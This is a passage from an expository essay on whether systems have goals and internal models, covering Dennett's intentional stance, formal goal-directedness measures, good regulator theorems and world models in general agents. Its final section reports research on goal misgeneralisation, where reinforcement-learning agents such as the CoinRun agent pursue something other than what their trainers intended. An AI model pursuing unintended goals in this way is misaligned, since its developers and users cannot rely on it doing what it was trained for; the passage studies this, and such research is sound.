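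The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that attributing beliefs and desires could work so well only if the brain contained matching structures. Dennett replies that many small causes can together produce the pattern in behaviour without any of them resembling it, especially if selection or learning has favoured behaviour that makes sense. On his view, a goal attribution is therefore a regulatory model, but it can still be true or false.

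### A goal for every system

The formal version of this idea makes the problem of the lectern harder. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start from a complete account of a system's behaviour, which they call its policy. The policy gives the probability of each possible action for every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences the system will never receive. It leaves out the system's internal workings.

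They then define a teleo-environment, an imaginary environment with a goal built in. At each step, it responds to the system's action with a new sensor reading and produces a signal for success or no success. The system never receives that signal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a better chance of bringing about success at least once. An observer may then describe the system as believing it is in such an environment and wanting that success. The beliefs can be wildly false, because the real environment plays no part in the definition.

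A teleo-environment combines beliefs and goals so closely that an observer can't always separate them. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it already has. If it has, it is now in a room where action A would bring a second success. If it hasn't, it is in an identical-looking room where action B would bring its first. The agent should choose B, which makes success certain, because A would leave the chance at 90 per cent. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the agent was sure it was in the less likely room.

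Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. The easiest one to construct is an environment in which success is impossible, so all policies are equally good. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) similarly shows that every variable in a causal model counts as an agent if its goal is allowed to value all outcomes equally. Such a goal is compatible with any behaviour, so attributing it to a system doesn't help predict what the system will do.

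More troublingly, for every deterministic system, meaning one that involves no chance, there is a teleo-environment in which its behaviour is the *only* optimal policy. The observer just supposes that any departure from what the system actually does would permanently rule out success. On this interpretation, the lectern believes that moving would prevent it from ever achieving its goal.

No random policy can be uniquely optimal in this way. McGregor and colleagues prove this in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by treating a random policy as a mixture of others. If a device tosses a fair coin to decide whether to turn left or right, its chance of success is an average:

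chance with the coin = ½ × chance if it turns left + ½ × chance if it turns right

If the coin is optimal, neither turn can do better than the average, so both must equal it, and a device that always turned left would do just as well.

The result can change for agents with limited memory. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a motorway, but can't tell the exits apart or remember whether one has gone by. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. The only optimal policy for such a driver is to choose at random, turning off with a probability of one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

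The theorem shows that we can't identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. The lectern is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, but a mouse that goes to the cheese 99 times in 100 isn't uniquely optimal for any, because of its one lapse. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and it leads them to doubt that such a test could distinguish agents from other systems in principle.

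It is a weaker objection to Dennett, who thought an interpretation had to be useful as well as possible. An interpretation in which the system must "do exactly this or lose everything" is no shorter than a list of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. McGregor and colleagues accept that such explanations will rarely be useful, and that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) suggests ranking them by the length of the computer program needed to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. The shorter the program, the stronger the evidence that the pattern is really in the system and was not put there by the interpreter.

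### How well a goal predicts a mouse

The main practical answer to the charge of triviality is to measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A researcher first chooses the decisions to study and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the system is assumed to value it. For each achievable level of success, the researcher then finds the most random policy that achieves it. The resulting predictions assume nothing about the system except how well it pursues the goal.

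The score compares the best of these predictions with a pure guess. If the system has n options, then

score = highest average of ln(predicted probability of the option taken) − ln(1/n)

Suppose a mouse stands between two arms of a maze. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and the mouse can smell where it is. The goal is getting the cheese, so each prediction in the set has the form "it goes to the cheese with probability p". A guess gives each arm a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.693.

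If the mouse always gets the cheese, the best prediction has p = 1. Since ln 1 is zero, the score is 0 + 0.693 = 0.693, or ln 2, the highest possible for one choice between two options. If the mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has p = 0.8, and its average is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.500

The score is then −0.500 + 0.693 = 0.193, so a mouse that gets the cheese four times in five scores little more than a quarter of the maximum. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, because no prediction improves on the guess.

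The same calculation works for other goals, such as being in the left arm:

| What the mouse does | How often it gets the cheese | Score for getting the cheese | Score for being in the left arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time, on either side | 80% | 0.193 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
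| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.693 | 0 |

A mouse that always turns left behaves with perfect regularity, but "it wants the cheese" doesn't help to predict what it does when the cheese moves. If the cheese were always on the left, this mouse would get 0.693 for both goals, and so would a mouse that really followed the cheese, so the score couldn't distinguish them. The maze program was trained entirely under such conditions. The score applies only to the circumstances in which the researcher measures it, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal may be one that still predicts well when the circumstances change.

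The mouse that avoids the cheese gets the top score because the score measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. A researcher who wants to separate seeking from avoiding can make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

MacDermott and colleagues also recommend keeping the system's own actions out of the utility function. The goal then has to be an outcome, and the mouse can fail to fit it. If the function also scored actions, we could give a point for whatever the mouse does in each situation, and every mouse with deterministic behaviour would get the top score. This is the same kind of goal as the lectern's "do exactly this". Scoring a language model on how well it pursues the text it produces would be uninformative for the same reason.

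This precaution depends on which outcomes the researcher chooses. "Being in the left arm" counts as an outcome, but in this maze it is the same as having turned left. A mouse with a stiff leg that could only turn one way might score 0.693 for it. To find out whether the mouse is heading for that arm, a researcher would have to start it from the other end of the maze, where reaching the arm requires a right turn.

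An alternative is to allow any utility function but penalise complicated ones. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a definition of this kind by Vanessa Kosoy, which treats policies and goals as less probable the more complicated they are. This penalises the "do exactly this" goal heavily when the behaviour is intricate, but it is less effective at excluding the lectern, whose goal is very simple.

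MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid, where wind sometimes pushed it toward a cliff. When they raised the share of random moves from a tenth to half, the agent's score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to 0.2. In another experiment, they kept the agent's behaviour optimal but made the task easier by widening the target from one square to four. The score for reaching the target fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many policies now did well and reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they searched by computer for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better.

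These scores are much higher than the mouse's because the agent makes many decisions, each of which can add evidence. A mouse that always chose correctly would score 6.93 over ten separate choices between two arms. A higher score can therefore reflect a longer task, so we would learn little about whether a mouse or a robot was more goal-directed by comparing their raw scores.

### Stones, black holes and a second mouse

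In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard test this measure on several awkward cases. If the maze contains no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting it, so a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally. A stone that craves cheese is also behaving optimally, because it can't move and so does as well as any stone could. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

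The measure gives zero in all three cases. If nothing the system does affects its chance of success, the only prediction in the set is the most random policy, which is the same as the guess. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may resolve the case of the stone, but they object that zero is also the *highest* score available there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true but harmless, since the degree is zero. They are less sure about the black hole, because the answer depends on how we model the mouse's influence. If the only outcome in the model is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy scores zero.

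The stone is harder to exclude if a researcher models it as having two options, staying and leaving, and the goal of being where it is. It always stays, so it scores 0.693, and Dennett's lectern could score the same. The measure excludes the stone and the lectern only if the researcher lists the options they really have, and a stone has only one. There is a principled reason to do this, because MacDermott and colleagues require the researcher to be able to run other policies in the same environment, and nobody can run one in which the stone leaves. But applying that requirement depends on knowing what stones can do, which the formula doesn't provide.

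A better objection behind these examples is that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. A caged mouse that wants the cheese scores zero, like the stone. Tom Everitt and colleagues try to avoid this confusion in behavioural tests of language models by first measuring what a system can do. MacDermott and colleagues claim more modestly that a score measures how much evidence some behaviour gives of a goal, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show that the goal is absent. This is reasonable, but it gives up Dennett's claim that there is nothing more to a goal than the prediction. If the caged mouse has a goal that its behaviour doesn't show, something other than its behaviour must make that true. Dennett could appeal to what the mouse would do if someone opened the cage, but the example of the dog in the cave showed that conditionals of this kind are unreliable.

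Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. If a mouse goes to the cheese, is its goal this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger? Would it go for mozzarella, or for cheese that it couldn't eat until tomorrow? However many conditions we include in the description of the goal, somebody can add one more. Researchers can test some of these conditions by changing the cheese, as psychologists do when they feed a rat one food until it loses interest, but they can't test them all.

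The measure also has this problem, and one of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems makes it worse. If the mouse's choices affect its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese, the score for getting the cheese must be at least as high as the score for a full stomach. A researcher who always chose the goal with the highest score would therefore tend to pick the step before the one the mouse cared about.

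However, the same problem affects people, and hardly anyone concludes that people have no goals. Dennett imagines a waiter asking a customer who ordered baked beans how many they want. The customer wanted some beans, but no exact number. The question of whether a mouse wants this brand of mozzarella may similarly have no answer. That counts against the idea that every system has one precise goal, but not against the claim that this mouse is after the cheese rather than the left arm, since the two scores differ as much as possible.

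Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Both mice smell the cheese, observe each other's decision and move at the same moment, so each decision depends on the other. The causal models behind the measure don't allow such loops. Researchers can model the problem as a game, but they must then assume that the mice are either cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the researcher has to model that reasoning too.

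This objection doesn't rule out the measure in principle. Real mice can't respond to a decision that hasn't happened yet, and if each responds to what the other did a moment ago, every influence runs forward in time and there is no loop. A researcher could then treat one mouse as part of the other's surroundings. The objection is stronger in practice. The score would apply only to a mouse facing that particular rival, and MacDermott and colleagues, who have tried the computation only on small problems, admit that it may be unmanageable in large ones.

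Xu and Rivera train a second program to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, which might seem to avoid the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

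This is weak evidence that the goals aren't there. The connection strengths fix how each network responds to any input, so anyone could discover its task by running it on a few examples. The information was in the network, but the classifiers failed to extract it. Other researchers did find goals inside the maze-solving network. The experiment does show that a system's goal can be hard to identify by looking inside it.

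### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They adopt a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a further, arbitrary choice. They call these four choices together a reference frame.

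The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how they are using it. With a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole program or around its last few layers. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in the model. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we don't say the wall acted, because we trace the fall back to the crane. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20, and that a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

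Their argument about adaptation concerns a system that gives a fixed response to each input. Its output varies with the situation, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule linking inputs to outputs has to change.

Two people who disagree about that example may agree on everything the system does and would do, and differ only over what "adaptive" means, in which case defining the word ends the disagreement. The choice of boundary instead determines which system we are asking about. Someone who measures the person with the stick and someone who measures the person without it are answering separate questions, and both answers can be correct. Neither example shows that the answer to a definite question is arbitrary.

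The phrase "reference frame" suggests a comparison with motion. A passenger in a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but this doesn't make speed arbitrary. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, so they know that the two figures describe the same motion. But Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames mathematically and have no such rules. If a thermostat is an agent in one frame and not in another, their argument doesn't show whether the two judgements express the same fact or apply different standards.

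Abel and colleagues suggest choosing between frames by preferring those that predict or explain more. This is Dennett's test again, and it makes the choice much less arbitrary than their main claim implies. Saying that a rock wants to convince us it is a rock fails the test, because it doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't predict otherwise.

### How much the observer's choices settle

A researcher who measures goal-directedness has to choose a candidate goal, a list of options and a range of circumstances, but she can't choose the result. If she tests whether the mouse that always turns left is after the cheese, and the cheese moves, she will measure zero goal-directedness. Goal attributions are therefore not entirely arbitrary. The universality theorem shows that every system has some goal that fits it, but not that a *given* goal fits, and people who attribute goals nearly always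 have a particular one in mind.

The choices are also open to criticism. A goal that predicts a mouse's behaviour in one maze is less informative than one that still predicts it when the researcher moves the cheese, blocks a path or adds a rival. A researcher who leaves the cheese in one place has chosen badly, and another can show this by moving it. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score measures a property of the mouse independently of how somebody modelled it. But the score can still tell us something about the mouse, just as a passenger's speed relative to the track tells us something about the passenger.

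Like the behavioural view, the observer's view has no natural cut-off. The 80 per cent mouse scores 0.193, and no fact about mice determines whether that is enough for having a goal. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of Dennett's argument, recommends replacing the question of whether a system is an agent with the question of how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what we know. That is good advice for prediction, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the thermostat has a goal, because the answer is that it has one to a slight extent and we rarely need to mention it.

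The view also leaves open what inside a system makes the attribution succeed, though Dennett thinks success limits what could be there. A thermostat's states aren't specifically about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose an engineer gives it a camera that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to order fuel from the cheapest supplier. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, until in practice only one interpretation of its states is left. Dennett says such a device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. Whether it must also contain a model of the room is a further question, and Virgo and colleagues have proved a theorem about regulators that bears on it.

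## Whether a good regulator must contain a model

If nothing could regulate well without an internal model, good behaviour alone would be evidence of representation. We could tell from a room's steady temperature that its thermostat contained a model of the room, without opening the casing. "The room stays at 20 degrees" would still be a regulatory model, but it would imply a constitutive one. Although several theorems seem to support this inference, "model" has different senses in them. The only sense that covers every regulator is so weak that a doorstop also has a model.

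### What Conant and Ashby proved

The idea that a good regulator must contain a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Engineers in the 1960s saw building a model as one of many ways to design a regulator. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that a model was necessary, both for airport control towers and for brains.

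In Conant and Ashby's set-up, an event happens, the regulator responds, and the event and the response together determine the outcome. When a pheasant flies past a hunter, for example, the event includes the bird's angle and the wind, the response depends on the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Regulation is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by the entropy of the outcomes, which is their average "surprise" in the same sense as in the free energy principle. A room that is always at 12 degrees does as well by this measure as one that is always at 20, because the entropy is zero in both cases.

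Suppose the room reaches 20 degrees on frosty days if the heater is on and 12 if it is off. A regulator that sometimes switches the heater on and sometimes leaves it off on those days makes the outcomes vary more than they need to. An optimal regulator therefore never responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes. It may still choose between responses with the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby remove this choice by keeping only one response to each event, and call the result the simplest optimal regulator. The event then determines the response, which is all they mean by calling the regulator a model of the system.

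This is much less than their title claims. They admit that a regulator that picks one of the two heaters at random does just as well without being a model, though they call it "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise a worse problem in *General agents contain world models*. An optimal regulator may respond to every event in the same way. For example, a deep cellar might stay at 12 degrees in all weather as long as nobody heats it, so its simplest optimal regulator would be a heater that is always off. By Conant and Ashby's definition this heater is a model of the weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Conant and Ashby conclude that the brain must model its environment, but their proof supports this only in this very weak sense of "model".

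### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a better argument. Suppose the temperature outside rises and falls every 24 hours, and a heater keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees. The heater has to produce more heat at night, but its thermometer reads 20 at both midnight and noon, so the controller can't use the reading to time the change. Something in the controller must be going through a 24-hour cycle of its own. More generally, a controller that completely cancels a disturbance must contain something that can generate the same pattern, which engineers call the internal model principle.

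If the disturbance is steady, the internal model can be very simple. In Room B, for example, the heater's output settles at the level that balances the leak and needs no further correction.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind one general version of the principle:

- The environment produces disturbances but is not affected by them or by the controller, and the controller responds to the thing it regulates.
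- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs on its own, without responding to the thing it regulates.
- In the long run, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of everything else.

If all four hold, every state of the environment corresponds to a state of the controller, and the two change in step.

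Baltieri and colleagues consider some of these assumptions very strong. For example, if gusts of wind keep disturbing a room that only has to stay between 19 and 21 degrees, the controller has to keep responding to the temperature, so it never runs on its own. They find the final assumption hard to justify at all, and it would fail in a house where two heaters could split the heating differently in the same weather. Without it, they can still show that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

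They add that a model here is a correspondence that a theorist draws between two systems, rather than a mechanism inside one of them. That seems too weak for the heater with the 24-hour cycle, since an engineer who opened its controller would have to find something that kept time. A controller with a second thermometer outdoors wouldn't need the clock, however, so success can justify a constitutive claim only if the controller cancels the disturbance completely and has no other information about it.

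### Watt's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's steam governor to argue that regulation doesn't need representations. In this device, which Nagel also discussed, the engine spins two weighted arms on a spindle, and the arms close the steam valve as they spread. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how van Gelder contrasted the governor with a computer doing the same job, which would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor doesn't follow these steps. Its arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and engineers can use equations to predict how both behave without referring to representations.

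The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder thought that correlation alone wasn't enough. But the angle also moves the valve, and if its function is to gauge the speed, it can be wrong in the same way as the thermostat's strip. If the drive to the spindle slips, the arms will drop while the engine races, and the valve will open when it should close. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* suggests that people resist calling the angle a representation mainly because the governor's parts act on one another by force. That is a poor reason, since any physical representation has to act on something.

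Even if the angle represents the speed, it isn't a model of the engine, because it follows only the present speed. The governor has no state that represents what the speed will be or what would happen if the valve opened further.

The governor is also an imperfect regulator. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) sets out the standard simplified equations, in which the square of the engine's steady speed is inversely proportional to its load. If the load doubles, the engine settles at about 71 per cent of its former speed. Like Room C, whose heater weakened as the room warmed, the governor reduces the effect of a disturbance without cancelling it. It is therefore not a counterexample to the internal model principle, which covers only controllers that reach their target. But it shows that a machine can regulate well enough for a factory without a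 model of what it regulates.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg also show that we can describe the governor as making inferences. They treat it as an agent that observes the angle of its arms, expects the angle to return to a certain value, and moves the valve to reduce the error in its prediction. They use the mathematics of the free energy principle to derive the usual equation for the engine near its resting speed. But they choose their assumptions to get this result, such as making the expectation settle almost at once and picking one constant for convenience. They note that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They think it would be a "category mistake" to look for this model inside the governor.

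### Being a model and having one

Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, distinguish between being a model and having one. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, apply this distinction to the governor. An outside observer can regard the governor as *being* a model of its environment, but it doesn't *have* a model that it uses to make inferences. A brain that predicts its own sensations does have one, which may be what allows people to imagine things and consider what might have happened. Seth and colleagues think the difference is a matter of degree. They would say a system has a model if assuming that it does leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise.

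Saying that a system is a model is much like giving a regulatory model of it, because its behaviour only has to fit its environment, whereas saying that it has a model is a constitutive claim. The two distinctions don't match exactly, however. The heater's output in Room B is a real state inside the controller that corresponds to the leak, yet few people would say that the heater has a model of the window. A better test of whether a system has a model would use predictions about its internal workings, such as how it would behave if someone altered the state that supposedly carries the model. New predictions alone aren't enough, since Dennett's observers make many by attributing beliefs, without claiming anything about what is in the head.

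### A theorem that covers every regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. At each step in their setup, the agent's state determines its action, the environment then changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response.

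An observer chooses a *good set*, which contains the acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.

Suppose that a switch controls the heating in a room whose temperature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. At each step the room warms by 1 if the switch is ON and cools by 1 if it is OFF, but never goes above 4 or below 1. The sensor then reports the new temperature. The switch goes OFF if the reading is 3 or above, and ON if it is 2 or below. If the room should stay at 2 or 3, the good set contains four combinations:

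| Switch and room now | Switch and room next | Still acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| ON, 2 | OFF, 3 | Yes |
| OFF, 3 | ON, 2 | Yes |
| ON, 3 | OFF, 4 | No |
| OFF, 2 | ON, 1 | No |

The only regulating set consists of (ON, 2) and (OFF, 3), which alternate for ever.

The *belief map* matches each state of the agent with the environment states that accompany it in the regulating set. ON goes with 2 and OFF goes with 3, so we can say the switch "believes" the room is at 2 when it is ON and at 3 when it is OFF. These beliefs change in a reasonable way, since a person who knew the room was at 2 and the heating was on would expect the room to reach 3, and would believe it had after seeing a reading of 3. The beliefs can also be false. If someone lights a fire and the room is at 4 while the switch is OFF, the switch still "believes" the room is at 3.

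Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs of this kind, according to which its goal is always satisfied. The proof is short because both descriptions contain the same information. If the system never leaves the regulating set, the room's next temperature is always among those that go with the switch's next state, which is also the condition for the switch's "belief" to change correctly. The proof assumes fixed rules and discrete time steps but nothing about the agent's internal workings, so we can't use the theorem to find out what they are.

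The beliefs also depend on which regulating set the observer chooses, even though the switch itself stays the same. If every temperature from 1 to 4 is acceptable, we can use a larger set that pairs ON with 1 or 2 and OFF with 3 or 4. We could even include all eight combinations, and then the switch would have no definite belief in either position. Virgo and colleagues accept that such beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, though they think the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

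A doorstop also counts as a good regulator, although it neither senses anything nor chooses an action. We can say that it "believes" the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. The doorstop has only one state, so this belief never changes, whatever the door does. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and advise against taking it seriously. The constant heater in Room A has an equally trivial model of its room, provided the window stays shut.

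At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's beliefs and next actions both depend on the evidence. The switch falls in between, with two beliefs that follow the temperature. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is, but they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model.

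They say their theorem is about "having" a model, because the agent's states stand for beliefs. They concede that on Seth and Tsakiris's distinction it might be about "being" one, since the observer supplies the beliefs. The attributed model is regulatory. An electrician who examined the wiring couldn't find anything to refute the model as long as the switch and the room kept behaving this way.

### Competence at many goals

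In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that a robot can do without an internal model because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues argue that this can't work for an agent with many different goals. One such goal might be to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, and then return to its charger. They assume that the agent can observe its environment's state completely, and that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one given state to another. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

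Richens and colleagues show how to work out those probabilities by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot has to press a button ten times, and the button works 70 per cent of the time. The robot can aim either for at most r successes or for more than r, and its actions show which it has chosen. If r is 6, it should aim for more than 6, which it has a 65 per cent chance of achieving. If r is 7, it should aim for at most 7, which it has a 62 per cent chance of achieving. If a perfectly competent robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r rises from 6 to 7, the experimenter can infer that the button works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time.

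By doing this for every state, action and result, the experimenter can recover a complete model of how the environment responds. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a P of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit is 0.22 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and 0.07 for one that can handle 101.

The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it always acts optimally. A thermostat doesn't meet the conditions either, because it can't take on new multi-step goals.

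Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method on an agent in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the conditions of their proof, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. The model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can't observe everything and to behaviour that involves chance. It also shows that goals made up of only two different subgoals are enough for the proof to hold.

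### Whether the agent uses the model

The experimenter recovers this model from the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do for each goal in each situation. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not use the model to plan, or for anything else. In principle, someone could list the answers to all the experimenter's questions in an enormous table. The experimenter would recover the same probabilities from a machine that looked up its actions in that table without predicting anything.

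Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, make a similar point about a program that uses a table to predict the next position in noughts and crosses. Its predictions are perfect, but they think it unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. Their criteria instead require looking inside a network. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner steers by a camera. Its network contains a model of the room if a simple calculation can convert the network's internal activity into the robot's position on a floor plan. An equally simple calculation must not work on the raw camera image, because then the network might have added nothing. The position should also affect the steering. If an experimenter changes the activity to correspond to another part of the room, the robot should move as though it were there.

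Richens and colleagues worry that tests of this last kind are circular, since a network that adjusts sensibly to such changes must already have a model of causes and effects. But the experimenter can make the change and see whether the network adjusts, without assuming that it will, much as psychologists test whether a rat will still press a lever for a pellet it has come to dislike.

Li and colleagues' criteria concern representing the present state of the world, while Richens and colleagues recover the effects of actions. A system could meet one standard without the other. For example, the vacuum cleaner might represent where it is and steer by fixed rules, without being able to predict where a turn would take it.

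### What success licenses

Some kinds of success are much better evidence of a model than others. In the simulated environment with 20 states, there are about ten trillion ways to choose ten places to visit in order. An agent could manage all of them without a model, by using a table of 400 entries that gives a good action for each combination of present state and next destination. The table doesn't include how likely each step is to work, so it wouldn't help the agent choose between two risky plans. Richens and colleagues' method relies on such choices for this reason. An agent that chooses well between many unfamiliar plans probably uses information about the odds, because storing every answer separately would take far more space.

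A controller can contain a model of its environment without representing its goal. The controller with the 24-hour cycle needs something that keeps time, but its target could be the balance between two rates, as in the version of Room B with the motorised valve. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the observer supplies the goal by choosing the good set, whereas Richens and colleagues supply it as an instruction. An agent that responds to different instructions in the same situation must have some internal difference that depends on the instruction, which is a reason to look for represented goals in it. But Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes this ability, so we can't use it to determine what an agent is directed at without an instruction, or when it has learned to pursue something other than what its trainers intended.

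## What trained artificial agents are directed at

Researchers who train a network know exactly what they rewarded, but the network may pursue something else. The maze program, for example, was rewarded for reaching the cheese, yet it ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. The reward explains how training changed the network. To find out what the trained network pursues, researchers need evidence from its behaviour in new conditions or from its internal activity.

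### What a training objective describes

The maze network takes in a picture of the maze and puts out a move. Its moves depend on the strengths of its internal connections, which are random at first. A separate program, the learning procedure, lets the network play, records the reward it earns and adjusts each connection:

new strength = old strength + step size × slope

The slope is how fast the average reward would rise if that connection became stronger. The average reward is the training objective, and "training raises the average reward" is an optimisation principle. This principle is more than an as-if description of the learning procedure, because the learning program stores the reward and calculates the adjustments from it. The network doesn't store the reward or calculate the adjustments. Its only input is the picture, and researchers could delete the reward from the computer after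 training without changing any of the network's moves. People are different because they keep learning while they act, as the online essay *Two notions of a goal* points out.

Even a well-chosen reward can fail to settle what the network learns. Suppose the network heads for the cheese with probability w and for the corner otherwise. While the cheese is always in the corner, both choices earn a reward of 1:

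average reward = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1

The average is 1 whatever w is, so the slope is zero and the reward favours neither tendency. Which one develops then depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn. If the trainers put the cheese elsewhere in 2 per cent of the mazes, going to the corner earns nothing in those mazes, and

average reward = 0.98 + 0.02w

The slope is now 0.02. That is a slight push toward the cheese, but it can add up over millions of moves.

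### Coins, keys and a bad guide

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar effect in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

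A success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its trainers intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the reward does not match what people want. The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin.

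*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two other experiments, neither involving a fixed location. In one, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it was following colour more than shape, although the reward had never favoured either. In the other, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

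The CoinRun agent also had two parts that responded to different things. An "actor" chose its moves, and a "critic" estimated future reward to help train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases and kept going right, away from the place the critic rated highest. Someone who found the critic's estimate inside the system and called it the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

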